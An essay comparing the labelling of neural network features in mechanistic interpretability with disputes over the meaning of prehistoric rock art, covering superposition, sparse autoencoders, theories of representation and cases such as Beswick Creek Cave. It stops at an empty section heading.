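# Overinterpretation of neural network features, examined through disputes over rock art

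## How features and rock art come to be given meanings

Overinterpretation is reading more meaning into something than the evidence supports. The risk is greatest when a pattern comes with no explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, study the insides of neural networks to try to work out how they turn inputs into outputs. They face this risk whenever they find an internal variable that responds to certain inputs and call it "legal language" or "deception". Archaeologists faced it much earlier with rock art, the paintings and engravings that people have left on cave walls and open rock faces across the world, mostly without any record of their purpose. They have argued for more than a century about what the pictures mean, and several confident interpretations have gained and then lost support.

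### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the network produces for a given input. A neuron is a single position in such a list. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts the network until its predictions are good, but nobody decides what the numbers inside it should stand for.

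This code is hard to read one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Reading single neurons would work if they behaved like the imaginary one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its activation is large whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and turning it up shifts the model's output towards blue things.

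The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a unit or a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers treat as one meaningful variable, and a direction is a particular mixture of neurons. In an artificially small example, a layer of two neurons has to represent three subjects. It could represent French text with the direction (1, 0), recipes with (0, 1) and chess with (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both French and chess, which are unrelated, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The overlap causes few problems as long as the three subjects seldom appear together.

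Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues showed that a neuron can become polysemantic without any superposition. In their example, a model has a single on/off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss (the penalty for poor prediction) of about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two words and the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two situations.

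Whatever the cause, single neurons make poor units, and the most popular replacement comes from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much smaller network, which learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + Dz$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is an offset that is the same for every input, $D$ is the dictionary (a table with one direction in each column), and $z$ lists the strength of each direction, with nearly all strengths zero for any particular input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the common training objective, which penalises both the gap between $h$ and $b + Dz$ and the amount of activity in $z$. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on a dictionary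 of 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the short announcement of that work, mentions features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Later dictionaries are larger, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used some with about 131,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time.

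The penalty on $z$ partly determines which features a sparse autoencoder finds. Suppose the two-neuron layer above produces the activation (1.4, 1.4). That could be chess at strength 2, or French and recipes together at strength 1.4 each, since both reproduce the activation. A sparse autoencoder that penalises total strength will represent it as chess, because 2 is less than 2.8, even if the text was a French recipe. The researchers who chose the penalty have therefore built in a preference. There are decent arguments that this preference may well suit how networks really work, but it is an assumption. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They left the question open, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have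 some existence beyond any one model.

### How a feature gets its label

Readability plays no part in the training. Šekrst and Geld (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that directions nobody could read would satisfy the objective equally well. A feature is initially just a column of numbers with an index, and someone has to describe it in words.

To label a feature, researchers run the network over a large body of text and record how strongly the feature responds at each token. They then collect the passages where it responds most strongly and write a phrase, the label, that describes what those passages share. People used to do this by eye, but language models now write many of the labels. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for neurons in GPT-2, an older model.

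Paulo and colleagues ran their models over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed a separate language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the tokens the feature responded to marked and the strength of each response listed underneath. One feature responded in passages about something returning to its former level, about wanting to circle back, and about people forced to retreat. The language model labelled it, roughly, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return, a reversal, or a shift in position, state or context. The label is sensible, but it is wider than the passages printed beside it, which all involve going back, while a shift in context could be almost anything. Only a handful of passages are printed, so there may have been reasons for the wider wording. Overinterpretation of features usually begins on this small scale,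 with a label that fits every example shown but also covers much else.

The label a feature receives depends partly on which examples are used to write it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest responses, they tended to get specific labels that described those passages well but missed the rest of what the feature responded to. Passages drawn evenly from every level of response could produce labels too broad to mean much. Practice still varies. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), the labelling model, GPT-5, was given only the 15 responses that activated each feature most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combined up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range, then had a second model predict, from the description alone, whether the feature would respond to text that had not been used to write it.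 Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, and they class a label as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected activating examples.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, does without the dictionary. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few fragments of English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from them. This removes the need for a separate labelling step. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can be good enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, so the labelling problem remains.

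*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into decomposing it, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. Researchers often validate descriptions through interventions, in which they deliberately change an activation to see what happens to the output. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature to change the model's behaviour. Patching copies an activation from the run on one input into the run on another. Šekrst and Geld give an example from work at Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

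### What a rock art researcher has to work with

Rock art researchers work from motifs, which are single figures or signs. *Old and New Approaches in Rock Art* (Korpershoek, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) separates geometric motifs, such as zigzags, dots and crosshatches, from motifs that clearly depict an animal, a person, a plant or an object. Errors are possible even at this stage, because engraved lines can turn out to be marks from butchery or toolmaking that happen to form a pattern, and some animals are so stylised that nobody can be sure of the species. One researcher working on Saharan rock art gave each of her animal identifications a confidence score, which seems a good habit.

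Archaeologists also study where motifs are placed, including which appear side by side, which lie on top of others, and how high on the wall and how deep in the cave they are. Overlaps show the order in which motifs were made, but not when. Most rock art is hard to date because it is on exposed surfaces, not in layers of soil that an excavator could date. Radiocarbon dating needs organic material, such as charcoal in the pigment. Another method measures the decay of uranium in the mineral crust over a painting, but it gives the wrong age if some of the uranium has leached out. This is one reason archaeologists still dispute the claim that Neanderthals made certain red motifs in Spain. At Serra da Capivara in Brazil, a combination of methods gave some ages of less than 4,000 years and others of more than 30,000.

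Researchers would most like to have testimony about what the images mean, but they rarely get it. In southern Africa, Australia and North America, communities with their own traditions of rock art have explained some of the images. Korpershoek and colleagues warn that many studies of such explanations rely on one or a few people, that meanings drift over the generations, and that translation adds errors. Researchers have no testimony about the painted caves of Ice Age Europe and will never be able to get any.

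The prehistorians Émile Cartailhac and Édouard Harlé at first rejected the painted bison of Altamira, in Spain, and Harlé published a report calling them fakes. Scholars at the time thought Ice Age people too primitive for such work. After similar caves turned up in France, Cartailhac admitted the mistake, and by 1906 he and Henri Breuil were comparing the European animals with those of hunting peoples in the Americas, whose rituals were supposed to bring success in the hunt. This comparison led to the reading known as hunting magic. Around the middle of the twentieth century, Max Raphaël and Annette Laming-Emperaire objected to such borrowing from living peoples, which archaeologists call ethnographic analogy, and looked for meaning in the composition of the pictures. Raphaël took the animals for clans, with their conflicts and marriages. Laming-Emperaire doubted the clans but agreed that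 the choice and grouping of species was deliberate. André Leroi-Gourhan counted which animals appeared together, found that horse and bison were the most frequent pair, and proposed that they stood for male and female. Later, David Lewis-Williams and Thomas Dowson connected the geometric signs with entoptic forms, patterns that the visual system produces in states such as trance, and read much of the art as the work of shamans.

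The paintings hardly changed as scholars reinterpreted them. Researchers discovered new caves, and Leroi-Gourhan's counts were real data, but nobody found a painter's account that settled what the paintings meant. The interpretations differed mainly because scholars started with different assumptions.

### Just-so stories

Biologists dismiss an explanation that comes too easily as a "just-so story". The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), which tells children how animals got their peculiarities. The elephant, for example, has a trunk because a crocodile pulled a young elephant's nose. Critics were making the comparison before the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom many people credit with turning the title into an insult. Glenn Branch gives earlier cases in NCSE's *Just-So Stories*, written for the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends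 the teaching of evolution. Lancelot Hogben used the comparison in 1918 against Lamarck's theory that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life, and the anthropologist Earnest Hooton applied it to an account of primate ancestry in 1935. In a 1921 passage in *Freud Resources*, Sigmund Freud reported that a critic had called his story of a primal human horde a just-so story, and he likened that story to the hypotheses archaeologists offer about prehistory.

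Gould still made the phrase famous, from 1977 onwards. He criticised, for example, an explanation of why male mountain bluebirds attack other males near the nest more fiercely before the female lays her eggs than afterwards. The explanation was that a rival might still father the chicks before laying, whereas attacking him afterwards is wasted effort. Gould allowed that this might well be true, but he objected to asserting it on little more than its consistency with natural selection. He and Richard Lewontin extended the criticism in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979) to the practice of breaking an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each one. This practice seems similar to using a sparse autoencoder to split up an activation and then having a language model write a phrase for each piece.

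A just-so story is an explanation that fits the facts it was made to explain but has passed no test it could have failed. It may still be true. In *Story telling*, Adrian Currie and Kim Sterelny argue that historical reconstruction depends on narrative, with imagination filling the gaps that time has left in the evidence, and that blanket scepticism about the results is unjustified. A just-so story differs slightly from overinterpretation, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. Overinterpretation can happen even after a good test, if the claim goes beyond what the test covered. For example, someone might show that a feature responds to French text and then claim that it represents French culture.

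### Why compare the two

Interpretability researchers and archaeologists are both outsiders interpreting patterns that came with no explanation. Both bring their own categories, which may not fit. Korpershoek and colleagues note that the people who made rock art probably saw their surroundings very differently from the scholars who study it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks, which may rely on concepts that have no natural description in human terms.

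The great difference is access. A researcher can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input at all, as Anthropic's researchers remarked with some relief when they announced *Towards Monosemanticity*. The same researcher can run the network again under identical conditions, or train a new one from scratch to see whether a feature comes back. No archaeologist can ask a painter anything, or have the cave painted a second time with one bison missing. (It is possible to ask a language model about its own workings, but Barez and colleagues rate such self-reports as relatively weak evidence that needs independent checking.)

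The labelling procedure described above makes very little use of this access. A person or a model looks at a selection of examples and writes down what they appear to share, which is close to what Raphaël did with his animals. The comparison with rock art is therefore still useful for these labels, though perhaps not for labels that have been through careful experiments. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features this way at $200. Interventions that test a proposed explanation take far more effort for each case, and Šekrst and Geld conclude that they do not scale.

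The comparison with rock art does not show that any particular feature label is wrong. It is the kind of argument from resemblance that rock art researchers have learned to distrust, so it deserves the same suspicion. It would be useful if researchers studying disputes over cave paintings found a kind of mistake that they could then look for in feature labels, using experiments no archaeologist can run. It adds nothing where better access to the network removes the difficulty.

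## What a feature label claims, and whether intent matters

Suppose a labelling model reads forty passages that strongly activate a feature, finds that all forty are in Russian, and writes "Russian text". The label looks like a single statement, but somebody who relies on it could take it in any of four ways:

1. The feature activates on Russian text.
2. The feature carries information about whether a text is Russian.
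3. The network uses that information when it deals with Russian text.
4. The feature represents the text as Russian, which means that it can also be wrong.

Each claim asks for more than the one before it, and each can hold while the next one fails.

### From activation to representation

A feature that activates on Russian text may be useless for recognising Russian. It could be active on 90% of Russian passages and also on 90% of passages in every other language, and a labelling model that saw only the Russian ones would have no reason to suspect this. To carry information about the language, the feature has to behave differently when the text is Russian. The usual measure is mutual information:

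$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is whether the passage is Russian and $Y$ is whether the feature is active. $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows $Y$. If half the passages are Russian, the uncertainty is one bit, and the feature just described removes none of it. A feature that is active on 90% of the Russian passages and 10% of the others removes about 0.53 bits.

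Many things carry information, though. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and nobody thinks the tree is keeping a record. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how several disciplines talk about representation and found that machine learning researchers fairly often require only that a representation carry information. One problem with this is that a state that carries information about one thing also carries information about many others. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture at once. The Russian feature likewise carries information about the Cyrillic alphabet, and probably about Moscow.

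A network may still encode information when the feature labeled for it is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a narrower feature can take over some of the inputs a broader one would otherwise respond to. A "Russian text" feature might therefore stay inactive on Russian recipes while the network encodes their language elsewhere.

A network may not use the information that a feature carries. Baker and colleagues describe states that contain relevant information in an easily readable form but have no effect on behaviour. In the example, a researcher could read the language from the Russian feature, while later layers might get it from another direction without using that feature. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed testing for use by reducing the information that an activation carries about a property, leaving its other information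 intact, and checking whether the output gets worse. Leaving the other information intact is difficult. Someone who tries to erase whether a noun is singular may accidentally disrupt the network's analysis of the whole sentence, then wrongly attribute the worse output to the loss of information about the noun's number.

Whether a network uses a feature also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a search system from which researchers remove information about language so that people can ask a question in one language and find an answer in another. Other researchers strengthen the same kind of information to make a model reply in a chosen language. The claim that a network uses a feature is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

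Now suppose the network does use the Russian feature, and its continuations of Russian passages get worse without it. Given a passage in Bulgarian, which also uses Cyrillic, the feature activates and the network mistakenly continues the text in Russian. If the feature represents Russian, it misrepresented the passage. If it represents the Cyrillic alphabet, it was correct, and the mistake came later, in whatever computation moved from Cyrillic to Russian. The activations and output are the same on both accounts.

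*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses the old philosophical question of what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Baker and colleagues use the example of people seeing faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces (in reality the responses differ), it would work perfectly judged by information alone, because it would reliably indicate "face or outlet". Its response to an outlet would be an error only if we add that the area's job is to find other people.

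Experiments can narrow down what a feature responds to. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention transliteration as a control, so a researcher could test a feature labeled "Russian text" on Russian written in Latin letters. If the feature does not activate on that but still activates on Bulgarian, the label is a poor description of what it responds to. But the result would not settle whether the response to Bulgarian is a mistake, because that depends on what the feature ought to do.

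Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. A feature that carries no information about language cannot misrepresent it. Misrepresentation requires a feature that is generally informative but that, on one input, leads later computation to treat the text as something it is not. In Harding's invented example, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation only makes sense if some part of the model can misrepresent parts of speech. Many of the labels people care about most also assume that misrepresentation is possible, because people use them to explain why a model failed.

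### Shape, subject and intent in rock art

Fred McCarthy recorded an engraving near Sydney in 1945 as a goanna, a large lizard. It was three feet long, with a groove half an inch wide and a straight tail that ended in something like a human foot. Decades later the archaeologist John Clegg came across the same grooves and saw a brush-tailed possum. In *How do we recognise rock art?*, Clegg suspects that McCarthy saw what he expected to see, since neighbouring sites have three goannas and possums are rare in the region's art.

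The two men broadly agreed about the shape of the mark but disagreed about its subject. Settling the subject would not establish what the figure meant to its makers or why they made it, because a possum could represent an ancestor or simply food. Even an expert can get the subject wrong, as Aboriginal testimony later showed at Beswick Creek Cave in northern Australia.

Clegg distinguishes the object (such as an animal) from the image (the marks on the rock) and the concept (in somebody's mind). Later visitors can examine the image and often the object, but not the maker's concept, and when they recognise a possum they are supplying their own concept. Some images never had a maker's concept behind them. A footprint is an image of a foot because a foot pressed it into the mud. A cloud is an image of something only when an onlooker makes the connection, and Clegg cites Hamlet telling Polonius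 that one cloud looks like a camel, then a weasel, then a whale.

When Russian text activates a feature, the activation is closer to a footprint than to a painting, because the text causes it through the network's trained weights and nobody made it to depict anything. The concept "Russian text" belongs to whoever wrote the label, at least until someone shows that the network has a similar concept.

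Clegg wanted to talk about motifs without claiming to know their subjects. He first described each figure geometrically, as a blob with knobs. An animal in profile has knobs on its ends and along one side, and a standing person seen from the front has them on both sides. This worked, but he admits that it was a nuisance and that familiar names are easier. He also tried putting an exclamation mark before familiar names. He wrote !kangaroo for a motif shaped like a kangaroo, to show that the name referred only to the shape and not necessarily to what the artist was drawing. He reports that people found such devices difficult and occasionally ridiculed them.

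Interpretability researchers face the same trade-off. They claim nothing about a feature by calling it 41,207, but nobody can keep track of 131,000 features by number, so researchers name them. A name based on a few dozen strongly activating passages supports about as strong a claim as !kangaroo does, and "!Russian" would be a fair way to write it.

Clegg once defined depiction without reference to the artist: "A picture is a depiction insofar as it resembles an object or concept." He applied this definition to striped animals in Australian rock art that other researchers had identified as thylacines, marsupial carnivores that died out on the mainland thousands of years ago. He collected zoologists' labelled drawings of each candidate species, worked out which measurements told the species apart, and scored the rock pictures on them. One picture scored 13 out of 17 as a cat and 15 out of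 22 as a thylacine. Anyone can repeat the procedure with different drawings, which is an advantage over judging the pictures by eye, but Clegg concedes that it leaves open what the artist intended. A score for how well a label predicts a neural network feature's activations is also repeatable, and it also leaves the question of intent open.

The omission is serious when an interpretation depends on intent, as it does in *The Signs of All Times* (Lewis-Williams and Dowson, 1988), which traces the grids and zigzags of Ice Age art to trance. In a comment published with the article, the anthropologist Robert Layton objected that a motif can have an entoptic form even if its maker did not intend to depict an entoptic image. Someone who drew a grid on a cave wall might have been recording a vision or drawing a trap. Layton also asked whether the artists recognized the "signs" as a category, or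 whether only analysts did because they needed a name for whatever did not look like an animal or a person. Another commentator, the art historian Whitney Davis, pointed out that even a perfect resemblance does not establish that one thing refers to another. For example, a forger who traces a signature does not intend to refer to it.

### What could stand in for intent

Layton's objection assumes that the artist had an intention, even if nobody can now discover it. Engineers intend a language model to predict text, but nobody intends feature 41,207 to mean anything. In a picture, intent provides a standard of correctness. If the engraver near Sydney meant to draw a possum, the lizard-like head is poorly drawn, and if the engraver meant to draw a goanna, the foot needs explaining. An account of what network features mean would need a similar standard that doesn't depend on intent, or a reason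 why none is necessary.

One view is that a feature's meaning lies in how later computation uses it. The argument is that a label should help explain what the network does, and only something that affects later computation can help explain that. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such principles "use" principles, and notes that researchers already follow them when they alter an activation and see what else changes.

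Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a careful version. An internal state represents something, he proposes, if it meets four conditions together:

- it carries information about that thing;
- the system is able to exploit the information;
- exploiting it enables behaviour related to that thing, and the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances;
- the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

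The last two conditions keep the theory from counting everything as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink its printer had. Its owner uses it only to get around, so for that owner it represents the streets and not the ink.

However, a feature's effects alone do not show whether it made a mistake. In the Bulgarian case, every effect is known, but it is still unclear whether the feature was wrong, or even whether it means "this text is Russian" or something more like an instruction to write Russian next. Harding defines error using a task and a measure of success. On this definition, an activation misrepresents a property if moving it closer to the truth, with everything else unchanged, would improve the output. That seems reasonable, but the standard for error then depends on which task someone chooses.

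Yetman would drop the requirement that error be possible. A driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well on the highways, and a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost, so accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. This is a good argument against tying error too closely to failure, but a weaker one for leaving error out, because the highway example only works if the map is wrong about the side streets. It may be better to treat the possibility of error as a test that any theory of content has to pass, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* does.

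A second candidate is the role for which training selected the feature. The idea comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that base meaning on biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped helped their owners survive, and this remains its function even when it fails. In the same way, a state in a toad's brain can have the function of detecting flies, and it misfires when a pellet triggers it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the argument to language models. Training retains the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection retains traits that help survival, so the trained weights also have functions. If that is right, the Russian feature's function is to detect whatever it tracked that led training to keep it, and it is wrong when it activates in that thing's absence. This standard of correctness doesn't depend on an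 artist's intent.

Training does not always determine which property a feature is supposed to detect. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all the small dark flying things around a toad are flies, selection favours "fly" and "small dark flying thing" equally. Similarly, if nearly all the Cyrillic in a model's training data was Russian, training favoured "Cyrillic" and "Russian" about equally. Interpretability researchers are better off than biologists because they can sometimes inspect the training data, or train another small model on data with plenty of Bulgarian, which also uses Cyrillic. These checks rule out some labels but cannot settle on a single one, because some properties will always occur together in the data.

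Another difficulty is that pre-training usually rewards a model only for predicting missing words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is hard to identify a function in this task that is directed at things in the world. The objection matters little for the label "Russian text", since language is a property of text, but it is more serious for "deception". Harding adds that current models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it is unclear which stage assigns the function. A dictionary feature has a further problem, because training selected the network's weights, while the sparse autoencoder was trained afterwards with a different objective. At best, the feature inherits a function from the activity it describes.

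Critics of teleosemantics also imagine a perfect duplicate of a thinking creature that came into existence by accident. Because it has no history of selection, the theory implies that its states mean nothing, however well they work. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) answers with the theory of Nicholas Shea, who holds that functions can also come from learning or design. On this view, the duplicate starts to acquire meanings once it learns from feedback and settles into stable patterns of success. Shea's definition of representation combines use with history. A representation is an internal state that has an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and takes part in internal processing that serves a task. A process such as natural selection or learning must also have stabilised the performance of that task. This is probably the most promising option for neural networks,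 although it still faces part of Fodor's problem.

The remaining possibility is that a feature label claims nothing beyond its usefulness to the interpreter. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a view of this kind about brains, which *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) summarises. On her view, a mathematical description of what a system computes provides the whole explanation. Words such as "edge" or "face" add no cause that the mathematics left out. They are a gloss that helps people connect the mathematics with a capacity they want to understand. Applied to networks, this view makes every feature label a !kangaroo permanently. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) puts the question another way, asking whether a thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for someone who reads it. A warm rock also carries information about temperature,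 although nobody made it for that purpose.

The view that a label is only a gloss is hard to refute, but it implies that a label can only be helpful or unhelpful, while people who audit a model need labels that can be true or false. An auditor who reports that a feature for deception stayed inactive means to state a fact about the model, and would not be satisfied to hear that another gloss might suit other purposes. Glosses also differ in how well they help predict a feature's activity. "Cyrillic" and "Russian" lead to different predictions about transliterated text, and at most one of those predictions is right. A defender can correctly reply that the mathematics explains the difference, but one label still fits the mathematics better than the other.

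Researchers don't have to choose among these theories for everyday purposes. If a label only helps them navigate a dictionary of features, it can be a shorthand description. If it predicts the effect of an intervention, it needs evidence that the model uses the feature. They do have to choose when they claim that a model misjudged something, or that it represented a statement as false and asserted it anyway. Such claims depend on a standard of correctness, and whoever makes them should be able to name the task or training that supplies it.

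### Whether every feature has a meaning to find

All of this assumes that the feature has a meaning simple enough for a person to understand. Critics call the strongest form of this assumption the "strong feature hypothesis". It holds that everything a network computes with has its own direction, that each direction stands for one thing a person could understand in isolation, and that a large enough catalogue of labelled features would therefore describe the network completely. A good deal of evidence supports the weaker hypothesis that networks represent many interesting things as directions. This does not imply the stronger hypothesis, because researchers who look for directions with simple meanings will mostly report the cases where they found them.

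One argument against the strong hypothesis is that a network might contain variables that mean nothing outside its computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a precise role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a person who looked only at the inputs that made it large would be baffled or would invent a meaning for it. If a network contained variables like this, the standard labelling procedure would label them anyway.

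A related argument is that "one simple thing" has no fixed size. "Dog" could count as a simple concept or as a compound of breeds. Similarly, a network might represent three colours and three shapes with six features, but a larger dictionary could reconstruct its activations with nine, one for each combination. Each label, such as "red circle", would accurately describe when its feature activates, but the dictionary would no longer show that the network represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every passage in the data.

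A deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing a statement of the rule. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations scored it slightly higher. The preference is real, but no single part of the program contains the reason for it. Some knowledge has to be like this, because if a network could apply a concept only by activating a feature for it, something would have to read the feature, and that reader would need to apply the concept too. Even a well-supported label such as "Russian text" therefore leaves out most of the explanation, which is how the network recognises Russian. That may depend on thousands of small adjustments that have no separate meanings.

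Defenders can answer that few researchers fully accept the strong hypothesis and that much of their work does not need it. Finding one worrying feature requires only that some features are meaningful. But the objections are serious for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe by listing its features and checking that none is dangerous, because that requires something close to the strong hypothesis to be true.

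Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more ambitious reply in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that copes with new data must have captured some of the regularities in its training data, so it contains structure that an explanation can match step by step. They conclude that explanations can be more than just-so stories. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They do not assume that those algorithms work with one direction per concept, so the conjecture could hold even if the strong feature hypothesis fails. But structure does not guarantee understanding, and they note that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

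The evidence for the structure is decent. Yetman describes an experiment that trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello that listed moves but no rules. A version whose training data lacked a quarter of the game tree still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for the original. A table of memorised sequences could not easily do that. This suggests the model had learned something general about the game, though legal moves alone do not show whether it stored that knowledge in directions that anyone could label.

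When a feature resists labelling, it may have a meaning that nobody has thought of, a role that makes sense only inside the computation, or no separate role. Rock art researchers face a similar problem. Clegg discussed an engraved panel from Valcamonica, in the Italian Alps, with the archaeologist Andrea Arcà. Several small pecked circles appear beside some duelling warriors, and Clegg suggested, not very seriously, that they were the heads of the defeated or footballs. Arcà replied that they depicted nothing, because the engravers had made them while sharpening their quartz tools against the rock. Clegg wanted evidence for that as well. If Arcà was right, the marks should show the point of a tool getting sharper.

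## Confident readings checked against known answers

Beswick Creek Cave, in Australia's Northern Territory, is one of the few places where researchers could check an outsider's readings of rock art. N. W. G. Macintosh, an anatomist, inventoried 81 motifs there and in 1952 named the species he thought they showed. A. P. Elkin, an anthropologist with closer ties to the local Aboriginal community, obtained readings from people who knew the site. When Macintosh compared the two sets in 1977, he found that about 90 per cent of his identifications were wrong.

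Incompetence doesn't explain Macintosh's mistakes well, since an anatomist ought to be better than most people at telling animals apart by their bodies, and he was only naming subjects. Smith, Domingo Sanz and Jackson (2016), in *Beswick Creek Cave six decades later*, treat the site, also known as Doria Gudaluk, as a lesson in how hard it is to interpret rock art definitively without local knowledge.

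The 90 per cent figure comes from one reader at one site, so it is not an error rate for rock art research. It was measured against testimony, which can also be wrong. It also has no baseline. If a painter could have chosen among twenty species, random guesses would be wrong 95 per cent of the time, so a reader who was wrong 90 per cent of the time would be doing slightly better than chance. The comparison does show that a trained observer's confidence was a very poor guide to whether he was right.

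Smith and her co-authors later recorded more motifs at the cave, some visible only after digital enhancement, so even the earlier list of motifs to interpret was incomplete. They also warn that an archaeologist with no other information might have inferred from a change in the art's style during the second half of the twentieth century that one people had replaced another. Local history suggests instead that incoming groups collaborated with older communities.

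Lewis (2016), in *Comment on Welch's 'Thy Thylacoleo is a thylacine'*, is more hopeful about identifying species without testimony. Several researchers had claimed that paintings in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia, showed the extinct marsupial lion. David Welch argued that they showed thylacines. Lewis agrees, but objects to Welch using a "dog-like" shape as evidence, because painted thylacines range from thin to stocky and from dog-like to kangaroo-like. He relies instead on details that exclude a species. Paws on the hind legs rule out a kangaroo, marsupial genitals rule out a dingo, and a tail curled over the back rules out a thylacine, which could not hold its tail that way. The researcher eliminates candidates until only one remains, or acknowledges that two are still possible.

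This method is better than judging by general appearance, but Lewis gives no error rate for it, and details can also mislead. Welch identified one striped animal as a thylacine. Lewis points out that the stripes across its shoulders match no known marsupial and that a human figure painted alongside it has the same stripes, so they may represent body paint. He thinks the animal is at least as likely to be a Tasmanian devil.

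### How a reading gets into the record

Expectation is one source of such errors. Fred McCarthy recorded the engraving near Sydney as a goanna, and John Clegg later saw it as a possum. It lay about 50 metres from an unmistakable goanna. McCarthy also missed the head and front legs of another goanna nearby, and recorded its hind legs and tail as a flying bird with a long neck, probably a swan or a crane. Clegg acknowledges that McCarthy was working fast and that the grooves may have been clearer in the 1940s, which could have made him more confident in what he saw.

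Nobody has testimony from the engraver, so the possum is a rival reading and not a known answer. Clegg could propose it partly because McCarthy had recorded the foot at the end of the tail, which did not suit a goanna. If McCarthy had left it out, anyone who relied on his report would have had no reason to doubt his reading.

In the 1920s Henri Breuil published a drawing of a figure in the cave of Les Trois-Frères, in southern France, with a partly human body and antlers. He took it for a shaman or magician, and it became known as the "Sorcerer". After seeing the drawing, Margaret Murray called the figure the first depiction of a deity, an idea Breuil later adopted. The historian Ronald Hutton argues that the drawing differs from the figure on the wall and that Breuil fitted it to his theory of hunting magic. Modern photographs do not show the antlers. The prehistorian Jean Clottes, who says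 he has seen the original perhaps twenty times, maintains that the drawing is accurate. The photographs do not settle the dispute, because the figure combines charcoal with fine engraving, which photographs often miss.

Whoever is right, scholars who worked from the drawing could not check Breuil's interpretation independently, because the drawing already reflected his decisions about which lines belonged to the figure. Photographs can also mislead. Lewis notes that one supposed marsupial lion looked heavily built partly because the camera was held at an angle.

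A person or model labelling a network feature also works from a prepared record, but researchers still have the network and can prepare the record differently.

### One neuron, several meanings

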